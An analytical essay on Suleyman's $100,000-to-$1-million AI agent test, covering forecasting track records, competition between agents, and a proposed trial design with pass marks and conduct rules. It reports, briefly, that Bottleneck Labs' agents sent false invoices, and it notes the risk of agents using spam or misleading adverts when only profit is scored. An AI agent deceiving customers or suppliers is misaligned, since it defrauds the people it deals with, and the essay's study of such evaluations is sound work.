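AI has often beaten expectations, which is a reason to doubt that the gap between its abilities in mathematics and business will last. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like a Millennium problem was about 2054. AI seems to have done it nearly 28 years sooner. Todd had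 given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights. People now say something similar about mathematics and business.

This is a good reason not to be confident that agents will keep failing, but weaker evidence that they will soon pass. The biggest surprises on Todd's list were in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress, either. The research group Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity benchmark, though, the same forecasters were 20 percentage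 points too low.

Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same rule held for Suleyman's February 2026 forecast of a pass by the end of the year, an AI would pass by autumn 2028 at the latest. But the rule has already failed for the forecast in his book, that AI would pass with a few human interventions within about a year. No AI has done so in the more than three years since the book came out.

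### What happens if everyone has such an agent?

Suppose the drying-rack agent finds a design so good that it can charge $68 instead of $48. It then makes the 70% per cycle it needs to reach $1 million in half a year. If other people can run equally able agents, those agents will notice the rack, order something similar and bid for the same advertising. At $68 the first agent has $38 left per rack before advertising. It takes 50 clicks to sell one rack, so rivals with the same costs can pay up to 76 cents a click before they lose money.

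| Price of a click | Advertising per rack | Return per six-week cycle | Time to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $10 | 70% | 26 weeks |
| 40 cents | $20 | 36% | 45 weeks |
| 60 cents | $30 | 13% | 110 weeks |
| 76 cents | $38 | 0% | Never |

If the price per click doubled, the agent would be just as capable as before but would miss its deadline, even if no rival undercut its price.

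The size of the market also limits how many agents could pass at once. An agent that makes a 70% profit on what it spends in each cycle has to sell about $2.2 million of goods to turn $100,000 into $1 million. If 10,000 agents did this in the same year, they would need about $22 billion in sales, more than the $18 billion that all of Amazon's new sellers took in during 2025.

Suleyman's test is therefore better at detecting an early lead than a widespread ability. The first capable agent might pass easily, while a better one might fail three years later because every shop has one by then. At that point, customers could be getting much of the benefit through lower prices, and the effect on jobs could be far larger than when the first agent passed. So a run of failures in 2030 would be hard to interpret.

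Copying may not take long. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, out of about $1,000 for the whole experiment. They warn that app stores might soon receive thousands of such submissions. Agents may also have similar ideas. Andon Labs' trial had only 15 businesses, but Claude Fable 5.2 ran one called Santa Picked Up while Astra was turning away a Santa actor.

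Competing agents could still grow by finding different niches, or by making things cheap enough to attract people who had never bought them. Human sellers already copy one another, and some shops still grow tenfold. Competition between agents also doesn't excuse the 2026 results, because a business that gets back 41 cents for every dollar it spends has no profit for rivals to take.

### Would the test become a target, or warn too late?

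A science commentator also objected in a 2023 Financial Times column that the AI industry tends to organise its work around its own tests, so that passing becomes the goal. The commentator argued that a million-dollar target therefore wastes an opportunity, because Suleyman could have challenged AI to do something socially useful, such as finding a new way to cut carbon emissions. Suleyman defended the target by saying that money is easy to measure and that anyone can grasp the result in a split second.

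His defence is reasonable. It could take years to find out whether an idea for cutting emissions worked, and longer to agree on how much the AI had contributed. Companies also have strong reasons to build agents that make money, whether or not there is a test. But the target still affects how agents behave. If the test scores only the bank balance, developers have little reason to penalise spam or misleading adverts, so the objection is a good argument for adding rules about conduct.

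The columnist also objected that by the time an AI passes, people may be unable to do much about it. Competition makes this worse, because the owner of the first agent that can turn $100,000 into $1 million has a good reason to keep quiet to avoid attracting imitators. The public might hear of a pass only after the owner had used the agent many times.

One reply is that a pass wouldn't transform the economy immediately. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of social change to depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. That would leave some time to respond, though less for harms such as fraud, which don't require companies to reorganise. A better reply is that smaller trials can give earlier warnings that a single threshold at $1 million would miss. The researchers who put the iPhone app in the App Store told Apple a month before they published,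 and Bottleneck Labs' agents were sending false invoices long before any agent could turn a profit.

### A trial that would inform both sides

A better trial would use several stakes, such as 20 businesses with $1,000 each, 10 with $10,000 and five with $100,000, for a total of $620,000. The small stakes allow enough attempts for luck to average out, and the large ones show whether an agent can use more money. Experienced sellers would run the same number of businesses under the same rules, bringing the money at risk to $1.24 million. Half of the sellers should be allowed to use AI, since most sellers now can. A company deciding whether to replace an employee would want to compare the agent both with people who have AI and with people who don't.

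To separate weak judgement from other causes of failure, about half of the businesses at each stake should start as small shops with a product that already sells, and the rest with only the money. If agents matched the sellers in existing shops but did far worse when starting their own, the likely problem would be finding something people want. If they did badly in both, the problem would be more basic.

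The organisers should fix the other rules before anyone starts:

- The trial lasts 26 weeks, and only money in the bank counts at the end, after refunds and unpaid bills.
- Each agent pays for its computing out of its stake, and each seller's account pays the seller a normal wage.
- A helper opens accounts, accepts terms of service and gets past checks for automated visitors, but gives no business advice.
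- Trading, gambling, spam and false statements to customers or suppliers lead to disqualification.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much human help they allow, and that they publish and analyse logs of the agent's actions. In this test, the logs should stay private until the trial ends, or rivals could copy a successful product. An independent accountant would check the bank records, and somebody else would read the logs for lies and hidden help. A final check three months later would catch late refunds and complaints.

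The trial could have three pass marks instead of one. The table shows what each requires of a shop that runs on six-week cycles and reinvests everything.

| Result after 26 weeks | Return per cycle | Net margin | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks even | 0% | 0% | The agent can find customers and cover its costs, unlike those in the 2026 online trials |
| Doubles its money | 17% | 15% | It runs a shop about as profitably as a well-informed human owner |
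| Grows tenfold | 70% | 41% | It has an exceptional product, an early lead or good luck |

Doubling is probably the most informative of the three. It requires a margin close to the 14.3% that the most financially confident owners in Youderian's survey reported, so a skilled agent should succeed fairly often and a poor one rarely.

Both sides should also publish their predictions in advance. A sceptic might predict that agents starting from nothing will cover their costs less than half as often as the human sellers. If the agents did as well as the sellers, that sceptic would have to give up most of the claim. If new models still did far worse than the sellers in three yearly rounds, while AI went on proving theorems, those who expect capable agents soon would have to explain why.
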